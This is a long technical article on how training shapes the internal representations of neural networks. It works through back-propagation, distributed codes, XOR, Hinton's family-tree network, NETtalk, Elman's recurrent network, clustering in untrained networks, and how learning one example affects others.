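# How training shapes the internal representations of neural networks

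## Hidden layers, distributed patterns and the distance between them

An artificial neural network is a computing system made of many simple units that pass numbers to one another along weighted connections. Training changes the weights until the network produces the right output for each of a set of inputs. Most networks have units between the input and the output, called hidden units, and the pattern of activity that an input produces over them is the network's internal representation of that input. The patterns for two inputs can be nearly the same or very different, and a network tends to respond similarly to inputs with similar patterns, including inputs it was not trained on. Since the mid-1980s, when psychologists and computer scientists in the connectionist movement found a practical way to train networks with hidden units, researchers have asked where these similarities come from.

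### Units, weights and layers

Each unit holds a single number, its activity. Each connection has a weight, positive or negative, that multiplies the activity travelling along it. A unit adds up its weighted inputs, usually adds its own constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed curve, the activation function. Networks of the 1980s mostly used the logistic function, which maps any sum to a value between 0 and 1. The textbook chapter *Deep Feedforward Networks*, by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville (2016), recommends a simpler default, the rectified linear unit, which replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

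The data fix the activities of the input layer, and the activities of the output layer are the network's answer. Any layer between the two is a hidden layer. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, describe hidden units as those whose actual or desired states the task does not specify. By this definition, the perceptron, an earlier type of network, had no true hidden units. It had "feature analysers" between input and output, but a designer set their incoming weights by hand and training did not change them.

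For a network with one hidden layer, two short equations describe the whole computation:

h = W₁x  and  output = W₂h

Here x is the list of input activities and h the list of hidden activities. W₁ is a table of weights with one row for each hidden unit and one column for each input unit. If a hidden unit has incoming weights 0.5 and −0.2, and both input units have activity 1, its activity is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. W₂ holds the readout weights, which turn the hidden pattern into the output.

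These equations leave out the activation function, so they describe a linear network. Michael Jordan's chapter in Rumelhart and McClelland's *Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986) shows that a linear hidden layer adds nothing to what a network can compute. W₂ and W₁ can be multiplied together into a single table, and a network that uses this table without a hidden layer gives the same output as the original network for every input. The hidden layer still has its own patterns, however, and linear systems are much easier to analyse than nonlinear ones, so linear networks are useful for studying how hidden patterns change.

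### How training sets the weights

Each training example, or exemplar, pairs an input with a target output. A common measure of the network's error is E = ½ Σ (y − d)², where y is the actual activity of an output unit, d is its target, and the sum runs over all output units and exemplars. Gradient descent lowers E in small steps. It takes each weight w, finds the rate at which the error rises as that weight rises, and moves the weight a little the other way:

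Δw = −ε ∂E/∂w

The learning rate ε is a small positive number. For example, a network might have one input unit with activity 1, one output unit, a single weight of 0.2 between them, and a target output of 1. Its output is then 0.2, the error is 0.32, and ∂E/∂w is −0.8. With ε = 0.1, the weight goes up by 0.08, to 0.28, and the error falls to about 0.26.

The calculation is less direct for a weight that leads into a hidden unit, because there is no target to compare the unit's activity with. Back-propagation handles this in two passes. The forward pass computes the activities layer by layer, from input to output. The backward pass starts from the differences between outputs and targets and carries them back through the same weights. To find a hidden unit's error signal, it multiplies the error signal of each unit that the hidden unit feeds by the connecting weight, adds the results, and multiplies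 the sum by the slope of the hidden unit's activation function. *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, a longer account by Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams from the same year, points out that the backward pass takes no more computation than the forward one. David Parker and Yann Le Cun arrived at similar procedures independently.

Hidden patterns thus change only as a by-product of reducing the output error E. If rearranging the hidden layer would not lower E, plain gradient descent does not do it.

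Hidden units that start with equal weights receive equal error signals, change by equal amounts and remain copies of one another. Rumelhart and colleagues therefore start from small random weights, and how small they are matters a good deal. With these starting weights, the hidden layer already has some arrangement of patterns before training begins.

### Local and distributed patterns

There are two basic ways for a group of units to represent a set of items. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, in *Distributed Representations*, call a representation local if it uses one unit for each item. In a distributed representation, a pattern of activity over many units stands for each item, and each unit takes part in the patterns of many items. Four items are enough to show the difference:

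| Item | Local, four units | Distributed, two units |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 0 0 0 | 0 0 |
| B | 0 1 0 0 | 0 1 |
| C | 0 0 1 0 | 1 0 |
| D | 0 0 0 1 | 1 1 |

A single active unit is enough to identify the item in the local code, but not in the distributed code. There, the right-hand unit is on for both B and D, so its activity narrows the choice to those two, and the left-hand unit distinguishes between them. In general, according to Hinton and colleagues, a unit stands for a set of items, and the whole pattern identifies the item where the sets overlap.

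A distributed code can represent 1,024 items with ten on-off units, whereas a local code needs 1,024 units. This compactness makes it hard to represent two items at once. If B and C were both active in the two-unit code, the result would be the pattern for D.

In trained hidden layers, single units rarely represent single items. In their chapter for Rumelhart and McClelland's collection, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams report very little tendency towards such local codes, especially when the network has more hidden units than the task requires. Single units are then hard to interpret, so it makes more sense to study patterns of activity across the whole layer and how those patterns relate to one another.

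### Distance in activation space

A hidden layer's patterns of activity can be treated as points in a space. If the layer has two units, their activities are the coordinates of a point on a plane. With n units, the space has n dimensions, but the arithmetic is the same. This space is called the network's activation space.

The smallest activation space is a line, which represents the activity of a single hidden unit. Rumelhart and colleagues trained a network to convert the two-unit patterns in the table into the four-unit ones, with all the information passing through one hidden unit. After 5,226 presentations, that unit's activity had settled at about 0 for C, 0.2 for D, 0.6 for A and 1 for B. On this line A is closer to D than to C. In the two-unit input code A is closer to C, because it differs from C in one unit and from D in both.

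With more units, the distance between two patterns is the square root of the sum of the squared differences in each coordinate. For a = (1, 0), b = (1, 1) and c = (3, 3), the distance from a to b is 1, and the distance from a to c is √13, or about 3.6.

The dot product, a different measure, multiplies matching coordinates and adds the results, so a·b = 1 and a·c = 3. A linear unit computes the dot product of its incoming weights and the activities that reach it. People often use the dot product to measure similarity, but Jordan cautions, in Rumelhart and McClelland, that a larger dot product does not by itself mean that two vectors are closer, because long vectors give large products. Here c has a larger dot product with a than b does, even though c is much farther from a. Dividing by the lengths of both vectors removes the effect of length and gives the cosine of the angle between them,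 which is 0.71 (45 degrees) for both pairs.

The distance between two hidden patterns limits how much an output unit's responses to them can differ. If the unit has readout weights w, its outputs for patterns h and h′ differ by w·(h − h′), and the size of this difference is at most the length of w times the distance between the patterns. Patterns that lie close together therefore get nearly the same output, unless the readout weights are very large. However, two patterns can be far apart and still get the same output if the differences between them cancel out in the weighted sum.

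The distances between all the patterns for a set of inputs make up the network's representational geometry, which researchers also use to compare whole networks.

### The exclusive-or problem

In a network without a hidden layer, the readout works directly on the input, so it can use only the similarities the inputs already have. Rumelhart and colleagues regard the mapping of similar inputs to similar outputs as the essential character of such networks. This is often desirable, but it makes some tasks impossible. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert analysed these limits in detail in 1969. The standard example is exclusive-or (XOR), in which the output should be on when exactly one of two inputs is on.

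| Input | Required output | Hidden pattern in a worked solution |
|---|---|---|
| 0 0 | 0 | (0, 0) |
| 0 1 | 1 | (1, 0) |
| 1 0 | 1 | (1, 0) |
| 1 1 | 0 | (2, 1) |

The task needs a hidden layer because no choice of weights lets an output unit solve it when the unit receives the inputs directly. Such a unit turns on when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is greater than some threshold θ. Input 00 must leave the unit off, so θ cannot be negative. Inputs 10 and 01 must each turn it on, so w₁ and w₂ must each be greater than θ. Their sum is then also greater than θ, so input 11 turns the unit on when it should be off. *Deep Feedforward Networks* shows that the linear model with the smallest squared error outputs 0.5 for all four inputs.

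Inputs 01 and 10 require the same output but lie √2 apart, while each is only 1 away from both inputs that require the opposite output.

The right-hand column of the table gives the hidden patterns from a solution in *Deep Feedforward Networks* that uses two rectified linear units and hand-chosen weights. Both units add the two inputs, and one then subtracts 1. The readout multiplies their activities by 1 and −2 and adds the results, giving the required outputs of 0, 1, 1 and 0. Inputs 01 and 10 now have the same hidden pattern. Inputs 00 and 11 also share an output, but their hidden patterns differ, and the distance between them has grown from 1.41 to 2.24.

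Gradient descent can find a different solution from one worked out by hand. Rumelhart and colleagues trained networks on XOR hundreds of times, and training got stuck only twice. One successful run used a single hidden unit and direct connections from input to output, and took 558 sweeps through the four inputs. They had already worked out a solution for this layout on paper, in which the hidden unit comes on only for 11, but in the trained network it came on only for 00. Both networks give the right answers, but the hidden unit groups 01 and 10 with 00 in the paper solution and with 11 in the trained one.

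### Where closeness in the hidden layer comes from

Some pairs of XOR inputs are already more similar than others, which makes it harder to tell what training has added. One-hot inputs remove these differences by giving each item its own input unit, as the local code does for A to D, so that every pair of items is √2 apart. *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (Hinton, 1986) used this kind of input for the people in two family trees because it does not bias the network toward any particular internal pattern.

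One-hot inputs also make the equation h = W₁x easy to interpret. Only one entry of x is nonzero, so the multiplication picks out a single column of W₁. An item's hidden pattern is therefore the list of weights leading out of its input unit, or that list after the activation function is applied, if there is one. Before training, these weights are random. Suppose that three items start at (0.1, 0.2), (0.2, 0.1) and (−0.3, 0.1) in a linear hidden layer with two units. The first two are 0.14 apart, and the third is 0.41 from the first and 0.50 from the second. These distances come from the random weights and are unrelated to what the items are.

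Chance can also affect which items a trained network represents as similar. Rumelhart and colleagues trained a network on a task from Ackley, Hinton and Sejnowski, in which it has to reproduce each of eight one-hot inputs at its output after passing it through only three hidden units. In the trained hidden layer, item 1, with the pattern (0.5, 0, 0), was 0.71 from item 8 at (0, 0, 0.5) but 1.5 from item 4 at (1, 1, 1). Some inequality was unavoidable, since at most four points in three dimensions can all be equally far apart. But neither the inputs nor the targets favoured any particular pair, so the starting weights or the order of the training examples must have determined which items ended up close together.

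Two inputs may be close together in a trained network's hidden layer for several reasons. The inputs may have been alike to begin with, or the initial weights may have happened to put them close together and training left them there. Training may also have drawn them together, because of what the network had to output or because of the other examples it learned from. To tell which of these happened, one needs the distances between the inputs and between the hidden patterns before training, as well as the trained patterns.

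## Similarity that the inputs do not supply

Two hidden patterns can be close together because their inputs were alike, which is inherited similarity. Learned similarity is the closeness that training adds to what the inputs and starting weights would have produced. A trained hidden layer usually contains both.

In a network without a hidden layer, all similarity between patterns comes from the inputs. As Rumelhart and colleagues point out, whatever produces the input patterns fixes their overlap before learning starts. A designer can change this overlap by adding an input. For example, if XOR gets a third input that is on only when the other two are both on, an output unit can solve the task directly, with weights of 1, 1 and −2 and a threshold of 0.5.

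A hidden layer lets training find such recodings, but it does not remove inherited similarity. For two inputs x and x′, a linear hidden layer gives

h − h′ = W₁(x − x′)

Suppose the weights in W₁ are independent random numbers with mean zero and variance σ², and the layer has n units. The squared distance between the two hidden patterns is then, on average, nσ² times the squared distance between the inputs. An untrained layer therefore approximately preserves the relative distances between its inputs, and does so more accurately the wider it is. Inputs that form groups will form roughly the same groups in the hidden layer before training. One-hot inputs are all the same distance apart, so they have no groups for the layer to preserve.

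### Family trees with neutral inputs

Hinton relied on this property in his family-tree experiment. He drew up an English tree and an Italian tree, each with twelve people. The trees have the same shape, so every English person has an Italian counterpart. Each fact consists of a person, a relationship, and a second person, and the network must produce the second person when given the first person and the relationship. With twelve relationships, from father and mother to nephew and niece, the trees contain 104 facts.

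The network has 24 input units for people and 12 for relationships. The person units feed one group of six hidden units, and the relationship units feed a separate group of six. Both groups feed a layer of 12 hidden units, which feeds a layer of six, which feeds 24 output units, one for each person. Colin has two aunts, so when the input is "Colin" and "aunt", the output units for both aunts should turn on.

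The first group of six hidden units provides the clean test because its only input is the one-hot code for the person, which contains no information about nationality, age or family.

Hinton trained the network on 100 of the facts for 1,500 sweeps, starting from random weights between −0.3 and 0.3. After each weight change, he shrank every weight by 0.2%, a procedure called weight decay, so that weights that did not help reduce the error would fade. A weight changed only by decay would shrink to about 5% of its starting value over the 1,500 sweeps. Weight decay thus removed most of the initial randomness and made the trained weights easier to interpret. By the end of training, the network was correct on all 100 training facts.

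Hinton then inspected the weights from the person inputs to the six hidden units. Unit 1 mainly separated the English from the Italians. Most of the other units did not encode nationality, so each English person had nearly the same pattern across those units as their Italian counterpart. Unit 2 encoded a person's generation, with intermediate activity for the middle generation, and unit 6 encoded the branch of the family.

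Generations and branches don't appear in any training fact, but they are useful for working out answers. Hinton illustrates this with a hypothetical unit further up the network. It turns on when the first person is old and the relationship connects people of the same age, as "husband" does in these trees, and it then makes old people more likely as answers. One such unit helps with many facts, but it only works if the representations of old people in the layer below have something in common.

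None of the six person units encoded sex, probably, Hinton thought, because each of the twelve relationships already determines the sex of the answer. Everyone's aunt is a woman, so knowing the sex of the person asked about does not help to find her. One of the six relationship units did nothing except predict the sex of the answer. Hinton expected that a relationship such as "spouse", which leaves the sex of the answer open, would have created more pressure to encode the sex of the person asked about, but he did not report a run that included one. Still, the absence of such an obvious property suggests that the similarities in the layer reflect what the task required, and not everything that could be said about the people.

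The four facts left out of training test whether these patterns help with new cases. Hinton ran the training and testing twice, starting from different random weights. One network got all four facts right and the other got three. An answer counted as correct if the right output unit was above 0.5 and all the others were below it. Simple associations between people would have given the wrong answers, because in training the first person in each test fact had occurred with other answers but never with the correct one. In every test case, the network also slightly activated the correct person's counterpart in the other family, as expected if the two families share patterns. Eight test cases are very few, though, and the networks had seen 96% of the facts.

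### Vowels and consonants in NETtalk

Inspecting every weight is practical for six hidden units, but not for 80. For larger layers, researchers in the 1980s often used hierarchical cluster analysis, which turns a table of distances into a tree. The procedure repeatedly joins the two closest patterns or groups until everything belongs to one group. For patterns at 0, 1, 4 and 6 on a line, it joins 0 with 1 at a distance of 1, then 4 with 6 at a distance of 2, and then the two pairs. In the version called complete linkage, the distance between two groups is the distance between their farthest members, so the pairs join at a distance of 6.

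The procedure produces a tree for any set of points, including random ones. A tree is therefore evidence of clusters only if the distances within its groups are clearly smaller than the distances between them.

Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987), in *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, applied cluster analysis to NETtalk, a network that converts English spelling into speech sounds. NETtalk receives seven letters at a time and produces the sound of the middle one. It has 203 input units, 29 for each of the seven positions, with one for each letter and three for punctuation and word boundaries. Of the 26 output units, 21 stand for properties of speech sounds, such as the position of the tongue or lips, and the other five stand for stress and syllable boundaries.

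Sejnowski and Rosenberg trained networks on the 1,000 most common words in their dictionary. A network with no hidden layer levelled off at 82% correct, while one with 120 hidden units reached 98%. The similarities already present in the input were thus enough for most of the task.

For the cluster analysis, Sejnowski and Rosenberg used a network with 80 hidden units that had reached 95% accuracy. They averaged its hidden patterns over all occurrences of each pairing of a letter with a sound, such as "c" pronounced as in "cat". Clustering the 79 averages produced a tree that separated vowels from consonants completely. The tree grouped vowels mainly by letter and consonants more by how similar they sounded. They repeated the analysis for three networks with different random starting weights. The trained weights were completely different, but the trees agreed except in some details.

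It is hard to say how much of this tree is learned. Each letter has a one-hot code, but the input is a window of seven letters, so two windows can share several active units. Two pronunciations of "a" always share the active unit in the middle position, so similarity between the inputs alone could group vowels by letter. This similarity could also contribute to the split between vowels and consonants. Vowels and consonants tend to alternate, so the average window around a vowel differs from the average window around a consonant.

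The grouping of consonants by sound is better evidence of learning, because different letters can have similar sounds and their input units in the middle position do not overlap. Here the similarity comes from the targets, since Sejnowski and Rosenberg gave similar sounds similar output codes.

Sejnowski and Rosenberg's three random starts show that the tree does not depend on a particular set of starting weights. The tree could still come from the inputs rather than from training, because all three networks received the same inputs and they did not report a cluster analysis of an untrained network.

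A later network of the same type shows that a trained hidden layer can keep groupings that do not match the correct outputs. Bullinaria's *Analyzing the Internal Representations of Trained Neural Networks* describes a network with 300 hidden units that learned to pronounce all 2,998 words in its training set correctly. Its cluster tree still grouped "pint" with words like "tint", and "give" with words like "gibe", which differ by one letter but have different vowel sounds. The network could pronounce these words correctly because its readout weights respond to particular directions in activation space, not to overall distance.

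Bullinaria also found that averages can be misleading. For some words with the letter "o", the average patterns for different pronunciations appeared closer to one another than to the individual words they summarised.

### Word classes from word order

Elman (1990) gave each word its own input unit, as Hinton had done with people, but used a network with a memory. At each step, a set of context units holds a copy of the previous hidden pattern and feeds it back into the hidden layer. The new hidden pattern therefore depends on both the current word and what came before:

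hₜ = f(W₁xₜ + Uhₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the current input, U is the table of weights from the context units, and f is the activation function. Networks with this kind of feedback are called recurrent.

The network's task was to predict the next word. Elman used a program to generate 10,000 sentences of two or three words, such as "woman smash plate", from templates that specified which kinds of noun could go with which kinds of verb. The vocabulary had 29 words. He joined the sentences into one sequence of 27,354 words, with nothing to mark where one sentence ended and the next began. The network had 150 hidden units and went through the sequence six times.

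The next word was rarely certain, so Elman compared the network's outputs with how often each possible word followed. The cosine between the two sets of numbers averaged 0.916, where 1 would mean they were exactly proportional.

He then froze the weights, averaged each word's hidden patterns over all its occurrences, and clustered the 29 averages. The resulting tree grouped the words into classes that the one-hot inputs did not contain. It had one main branch for verbs and one for nouns. The verb branch separated verbs that always, sometimes or never took a direct object. The noun branch split into animate nouns, with humans separate from animals, and inanimate nouns, with groups for foods and breakable objects.

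Elman also tested a new word, "zog", whose input pattern the network had never received. He replaced "man" with "zog" throughout a new set of sentences and ran them through the network without further training. In the new tree, "zog" appeared where "man" had been. The network had learned nothing about "zog" itself, so the surrounding words must have determined its position.

This result shows how well the network uses context, but it also raises a problem for the tree. If context alone can place a word in the right class, some of the classes might appear even in an untrained network. Words of the same class tend to follow the same words, so their average hidden patterns could be alike without any learning. Elman acknowledges this possibility in a footnote and credits the point to Tony Plate.

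A linear version of the network makes the problem easier to see. The average hidden pattern for a word w is W₁x_w + Um_w, where m_w is the average of the hidden patterns just before it. With random weights, the first term places all words about equally far apart. The second term brings words closer together if they tend to follow the same words. "Cookie" and "bread" typically follow "eat", so they would start out closer to each other than to most verbs.

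As a check, Elman clustered all the individual patterns instead of the averages. No occurrence of a word ended up in another word's branch, and the higher branches stayed the same, so averaging alone did not produce the tree. But an untrained network might pass the same check, because every occurrence of a word activates the same input unit, and the preceding words differ from class to class.

### Clusters before training

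Kolen (1994), in *The Origin of Clusters in Recurrent Neural Network State Space*, later confirmed that untrained, randomly generated recurrent networks contain a surprising amount of clustering. He traced the clustering to the way these networks repeatedly shrink the space of possible hidden patterns, and concluded that cluster analysis gives little insight into what a recurrent network has learned from its task. He was less critical of using cluster analysis on networks without feedback, such as NETtalk.

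Tiňo, Čerňanský and Beňušková, in *Markovian Architectural Bias of Recurrent Neural Networks*, worked out what these early clusters contain. If the starting weights are small, each new input symbol brings any two hidden patterns closer together. Their distance after the symbol is at most C times their distance before it, where C is less than 1. With logistic hidden units, two patterns in a layer of N units can be at most √N apart. Two sequences that end in the same r symbols must therefore produce patterns no farther apart than

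Cʳ√N

For 16 units and C = 0.5, the limit is 0.5 after three shared symbols and about 0.06 after six. Sequences with the same recent symbols therefore form clusters, regardless of the network's later task.

These clusters can be useful for prediction. Tiňo and colleagues ran sequences of symbols through untrained networks with 16 recurrent hidden units and clustered the hidden patterns. They then counted how often each symbol followed each cluster in the training data and used these counts to predict new sequences. Their error measure is 0 for perfect prediction and 1 for assigning equal probability to all four symbols.

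| Sequence | Clusters from untrained networks | Output of trained networks |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in the intensity of a chaotic laser | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Artificial language with nested symbols | 0.68 | 0.52 |

The laser sequence depends mostly on recent symbols, so training improved the predictions only slightly. In the artificial language, the second half of each string mirrors the first, so the network has to remember symbols from further back. Training helped more here, bringing the error close to the best achievable score of about 0.48. This contrast can't be seen from the trained networks alone, so Tiňo and colleagues recommend using the untrained network's predictions as a baseline.

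In *Toward a Connectionist Model of Recursion in Human Linguistic Performance*, Christiansen and Chater (1999) compared the hidden patterns of recurrent networks before and after training. Tiňo and colleagues report that Christiansen and Chater found some useful organisation before training and named this tendency architectural bias.

Training may also reduce clustering. An informal forum post about the language model GPT-2, *transformers resist their own architecture*, reports that the model's transformer architecture by itself drives the patterns for different words and word pieces into clusters as they pass through the layers, and that the trained weights counteract this. The evidence is much weaker than the evidence for the small recurrent networks, but it is a reason not to assume that an untrained network has less structure than a trained one.

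There are two ways to separate learned similarity from similarity that was present before training. The more general is to repeat the whole analysis on the network before training, with the same inputs and averaging, and count only the difference as learned. The other is to use one-hot inputs, but this works only for a hidden layer that receives only a one-hot input. It does not cover the later layers even in Hinton's network, because the full inputs are not all equally far apart. Two questions about Colin share an active input unit and are √2 apart, whereas questions that share neither the person nor the relationship are 2 apart.

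Hinton's six person units meet the second condition, so his experiment is the clearest of the three demonstrations of learned similarity. NETtalk meets neither condition. Elman's word codes are one-hot, but his hidden layer also receives its own previous pattern, so he needed the comparison with an untrained network, which he did not report.

Some of Elman's groups are nevertheless hard to explain without learning. In his templates, intransitive verbs such as "sleep" and verbs of perception such as "smell" both follow nouns for humans, so the contexts before them should be much the same on average. They differ in what comes next, since only the verbs of perception take an object. The trained network still grouped the intransitive verbs separately. A more direct test would be to cluster the weights from each word's input unit, which start random and do not depend on context. If those weights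 formed the same classes after training, the similarity would have to be learned.

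## How learning one example changes the response to others

In Elman's network, "cookie" and "bread" have separate input units, so no single training step changes the weights leading out of both. If those two sets of weights become alike during training, the words must affect each other through weights that both use. In general, a weight change that reduces the error on one example, A, also changes the network's output for another, B. This side effect is the interaction between the two examples, and for a linear network a few lines of algebra give its size.

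### One training step on A

Take the two-layer linear network, h = W₁x and output = W₂h, and train it for one step on A alone. Let e be the list of A's output errors, actual minus target, and let η stand for the learning rate (written ε earlier, which is easy to confuse with e). Gradient descent changes both tables of weights:

ΔW₂ = −η e h_Aᵀ

ΔW₁ = −η (W₂ᵀe) x_Aᵀ

The raised T swaps rows and columns. In the first line, each readout weight changes by −η times the error of the output unit it feeds into, times the activity of the hidden unit it comes from. In the second line, W₂ᵀe is the list of error signals that back-propagation sends to the hidden units.

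Now present B. The new W₁ gives it a hidden pattern that differs from the old one by

Δh_B = ΔW₁x_B = −η (x_A·x_B) W₂ᵀe

B's output changes for two reasons: the readout weights are different, and the pattern they act on has moved. Adding the two effects, and leaving out a term in η² that is negligible for small steps, gives

Δoutput_B = −η [(h_A·h_B) e + (x_A·x_B) W₂W₂ᵀe]

The first term depends on how similar the two hidden patterns are, and the second on how similar the two inputs are. Similarity here means the dot product, so patterns with larger magnitudes make a term larger, and patterns that point in opposite directions reverse its sign.

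Whether the change helps B depends on what B's output should be. If e_A and e_B are the errors on the two exemplars, B's error measure changes by

ΔE_B = −η [(h_A·h_B)(e_A·e_B) + (x_A·x_B)(W₂ᵀe_A)·(W₂ᵀe_B)]

When the patterns are similar, a step on A lowers the error on B if both outputs need to move in the same direction, and raises it if they need to move in opposite directions. Swapping A and B leaves the expression unchanged, so at any moment in training, a small step on A changes the error on B by the same amount as a small step on B would change the error on A.

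Hinton thought networks generalise automatically because of this interaction. The hypothetical unit in his family-tree network that favours old people as answers would also work for a new person, Jane, once training had given her the pattern of an old person, but not if her pattern were chosen at random.

### Two items with one-hot inputs

With one-hot inputs, x_A·x_B = 0, so the second term disappears and a step on A leaves B's hidden pattern unchanged. One item influences the other only through the readout weights, W₂. Training on A changes W₂, which affects B's hidden pattern later, when B's own next step moves that pattern by −ηW₂ᵀe_B.

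In a small worked example, a network with two hidden units and one output unit is trained on two items, A and B, which both have a target of 1. The readout weights start at 0.4 and 0.2. The hidden patterns start at (0.1, 0.2) for A and (−0.3, 0.1) for B, two of the random patterns from the earlier one-hot example. Training alternates between the items, with η = 0.5.

| | A's pattern | B's pattern | Readout weights | Output for A | Output for B |
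|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0.10, 0.20) | (−0.30, 0.10) | (0.40, 0.20) | 0.080 | −0.100 |
| Step 1, on A | (0.28, 0.29) | (−0.30, 0.10) | (0.45, 0.29) | 0.212 | −0.105 |
| Step 2, on B | (0.28, 0.29) | (−0.05, 0.26) | (0.28, 0.35) | 0.181 | 0.076 |
| Step 3, on A | (0.40, 0.43) | (−0.05, 0.26) | (0.40, 0.47) | 0.361 | 0.101 |
| Step 4, on B | (0.40, 0.43) | (0.12, 0.47) | (0.37, 0.58) | 0.402 | 0.322 |

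At the start, A's error is −0.92, so −ηe is 0.46. Step 1 moves A's pattern by 0.46 times the readout weights and moves the readout weights by 0.46 times A's old pattern. The dot product of the two patterns is −0.01, so B's output changes by 0.46 × (−0.01), or about −0.005, slightly away from its target. By step 2 the dot product is −0.056, and A's output falls from 0.212 to 0.181, a larger move away from its target.

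From step 3 onwards, training on one item also raises the output for the other. B's pattern has now moved in the direction of the readout weights, as A's had earlier, and the dot product has risen to 0.061. Step 3 trains only A but raises B's output from 0.076 to 0.101, and step 4 trains only B but raises A's output.

The distance between the patterns fell from 0.41 to 0.34 after two steps and to 0.28 after four. The patterns became more alike because the same readout weights carried both error signals back to the hidden layer, not because training on one item directly moved the other's pattern. If the targets were opposite, the error signals would have opposite signs and push the patterns apart.

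If the inputs overlapped, training on one example would directly change the other's pattern. Suppose A and B each had their own input unit but also shared a third, so that x_A·x_B was 1. With the same starting patterns and readout weights, step 1 would then move B's pattern by (0.18, 0.09) as well, raising B's output by about 0.092, which is 20 times the drop caused by the negative dot product.

### Prototypes from superposed examples

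Interactions between many examples can produce something that no single example contained. *Distributed Memory and the Representation of General and Specific Information* (McClelland and Rumelhart, 1985) demonstrated this in a network without a hidden layer. Each unit receives an outside value of +1 or −1 and connects to all the other units. Training adjusts the connections until the other units' activities together predict each unit's outside value. Given part of a familiar pattern, the network can then fill in the rest.

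In this model, the memory of an experience is the change it made to the weights. The changes from all experiences add up in the same set of weights, which McClelland and Rumelhart call superposition. In their first test, they taught a network of eight units two patterns whose dot product was zero, one after the other. Learning the second did not affect the response to the first, as the formula predicts for such patterns.

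They then simulated a boy who sees 50 dogs, each once and each with a different name. Of the network's 24 units, 16 represented a dog's appearance and eight its name. They chose a random pattern as the typical dog, or prototype, made each dog's appearance by flipping each element of the prototype with a probability of 0.2, and gave each dog a random name. After training, the network responded more strongly to the prototype than to any of the distorted versions, although it had not been trained on the prototype itself. It had learned no connection between the prototype and any name.

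This happens because the prototype overlaps more with the training examples than they do with one another, so it benefits more from what each of them adds to the weights. An element of a distorted dog matches the prototype's element with a probability of 0.8, so the average product of the two is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Over 16 elements, a dog's dot product with the prototype averages 9.6. For two different dogs, the average product is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 per element, so their dot product averages 5.76. The random flips and random names vary from one occasion to the next, so their effects on the weights mostly cancel out.

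One set of weights can store several prototypes. In another simulation, McClelland and Rumelhart trained a network on distorted versions of dog, cat and bagel prototypes, with the dog and cat prototypes correlated at 0.5. After 50 rounds of training, each name produced the right appearance, with every element's sign correct, and each appearance produced the right name. The network also learned the three kinds when the names were missing. But a fragment common to dogs and cats produced a blend of the two.

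Superposition can preserve individual examples. When two particular dogs, Rover and Fido, appeared repeatedly among new dogs labelled only "dog", the network learned both of them and the prototype. Rover's appearance differed from the prototype in only one element, but the network could still give his name because training had made the weights from that element to the distinguishing name units especially strong. McClelland and Rumelhart attribute this to the error-correcting learning rule, which keeps changing the weights until similar patterns produce their different responses, whereas simple averaging would have mixed Rover with the other dogs.

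After the network had learned eight patterns, they also presented new distortions of four of them and updated the weights once for each distortion. The network then responded most strongly to those same distortions, less strongly to unseen distortions of the same four patterns, and least strongly to distortions of the other four patterns.

Exemplar models in psychology, such as Medin and Schaffer's 1978 context model, explain many of the same findings by keeping a separate record of each example and combining the records only when a new item calls for a response. McClelland and Rumelhart objected that such models seem to need unlimited storage and a way of searching through it. Their own model combines the traces as it stores them and keeps only the total. This makes it more vulnerable than an exemplar model, where adding a record leaves the old ones unchanged, because each new trace changes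 the weights that store all the earlier examples.

### Neighbours in spelling

Reading English aloud is a good test case for interactions between examples, because words with similar spellings usually have similar pronunciations. "Mint", "hint", "lint" and "tint" share a vowel sound, but "pint" is an exception. People read a word aloud more quickly if similarly spelled words are pronounced similarly, and this advantage is smaller for common words.

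The formula predicts both effects even without a hidden layer. If all the weights start at zero, the network's response to a word is the sum of the contributions from every training step, each proportional to the overlap between the spelling of that word and the spelling of the word trained. Suppose that each letter in each position has its own input unit, and that one output unit should be +1 for the vowel in "pint" and −1 for the vowel in "mint". If the weights change only at the end of the first sweep, "pint" contributes +4 to its own response, one for each letter. The other four words each share three letters with "pint" and contribute −3 each, or −12 together. The total is −8, so the network gives "pint" the wrong vowel.

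If "pint" occurred four times as often, it would contribute 16 and the total would be +4. Adding "pine", which shares its vowel and three letters with "pint", would raise the total by another 3. Frequency and agreement among neighbours therefore both add to the same sum. If the activation function that converts this sum into an output flattens at high values, extra agreement makes little difference to a word whose frequency has already pushed the output close to its limit.

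Further training corrects the exception, "pint". Once the errors on the four regular words are small, most of the remaining change in the weights comes from "pint". Each training step on it raises the weights from all four of its letters. Training on the regular words lowers the weights from "i", "n" and "t" again, but none of those words starts with "p", so the weight from "p" keeps its increase.

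In the late 1980s, psychologists trained a network with 200 hidden units to pronounce 2,897 one-syllable English words, presenting common words more often than rare ones. After training, the output was closest to the intended pronunciation for all but 77 words. For 14 of these, all rare, the network had replaced an irregular pronunciation with a regular one, such as giving "brooch" the vowel of "broom". Another 14 mismatches came from coding mistakes in the targets. The target for "jays" ended in the wrong consonant, but the network's output was closest to the correct one because training on words such as "days" had outweighed training on "jays" itself.

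A successor in the 1990s, with better codes for letters and sounds, learned all 2,972 of its training words that have only one pronunciation. It also read made-up words much as people do. For example, it gave "grook" the vowel of "took", which most words ending in "-ook" share, rather than the vowel "oo" usually has in English.

The network did not keep exceptions and regular patterns in separate groups of hidden units. The researchers removed one hidden unit at a time and counted how many exception words and how many made-up words the network then handled clearly worse. If the groups had been separate, units that mattered for many exceptions would have mattered for few made-up words, but the two counts had a weak positive correlation of 0.25.

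### When new examples erase old ones

In all these cases, the network kept training on the old examples while it learned the others. If training on A stops, nothing corrects the errors that later steps introduce in A's output. Each step on B shifts that output by an amount proportional to the overlap between A and B, and the shifts accumulate. In the worked example, step 2 undid part of the improvement on A from step 1, and step 3 restored it only because that step trained on A again.

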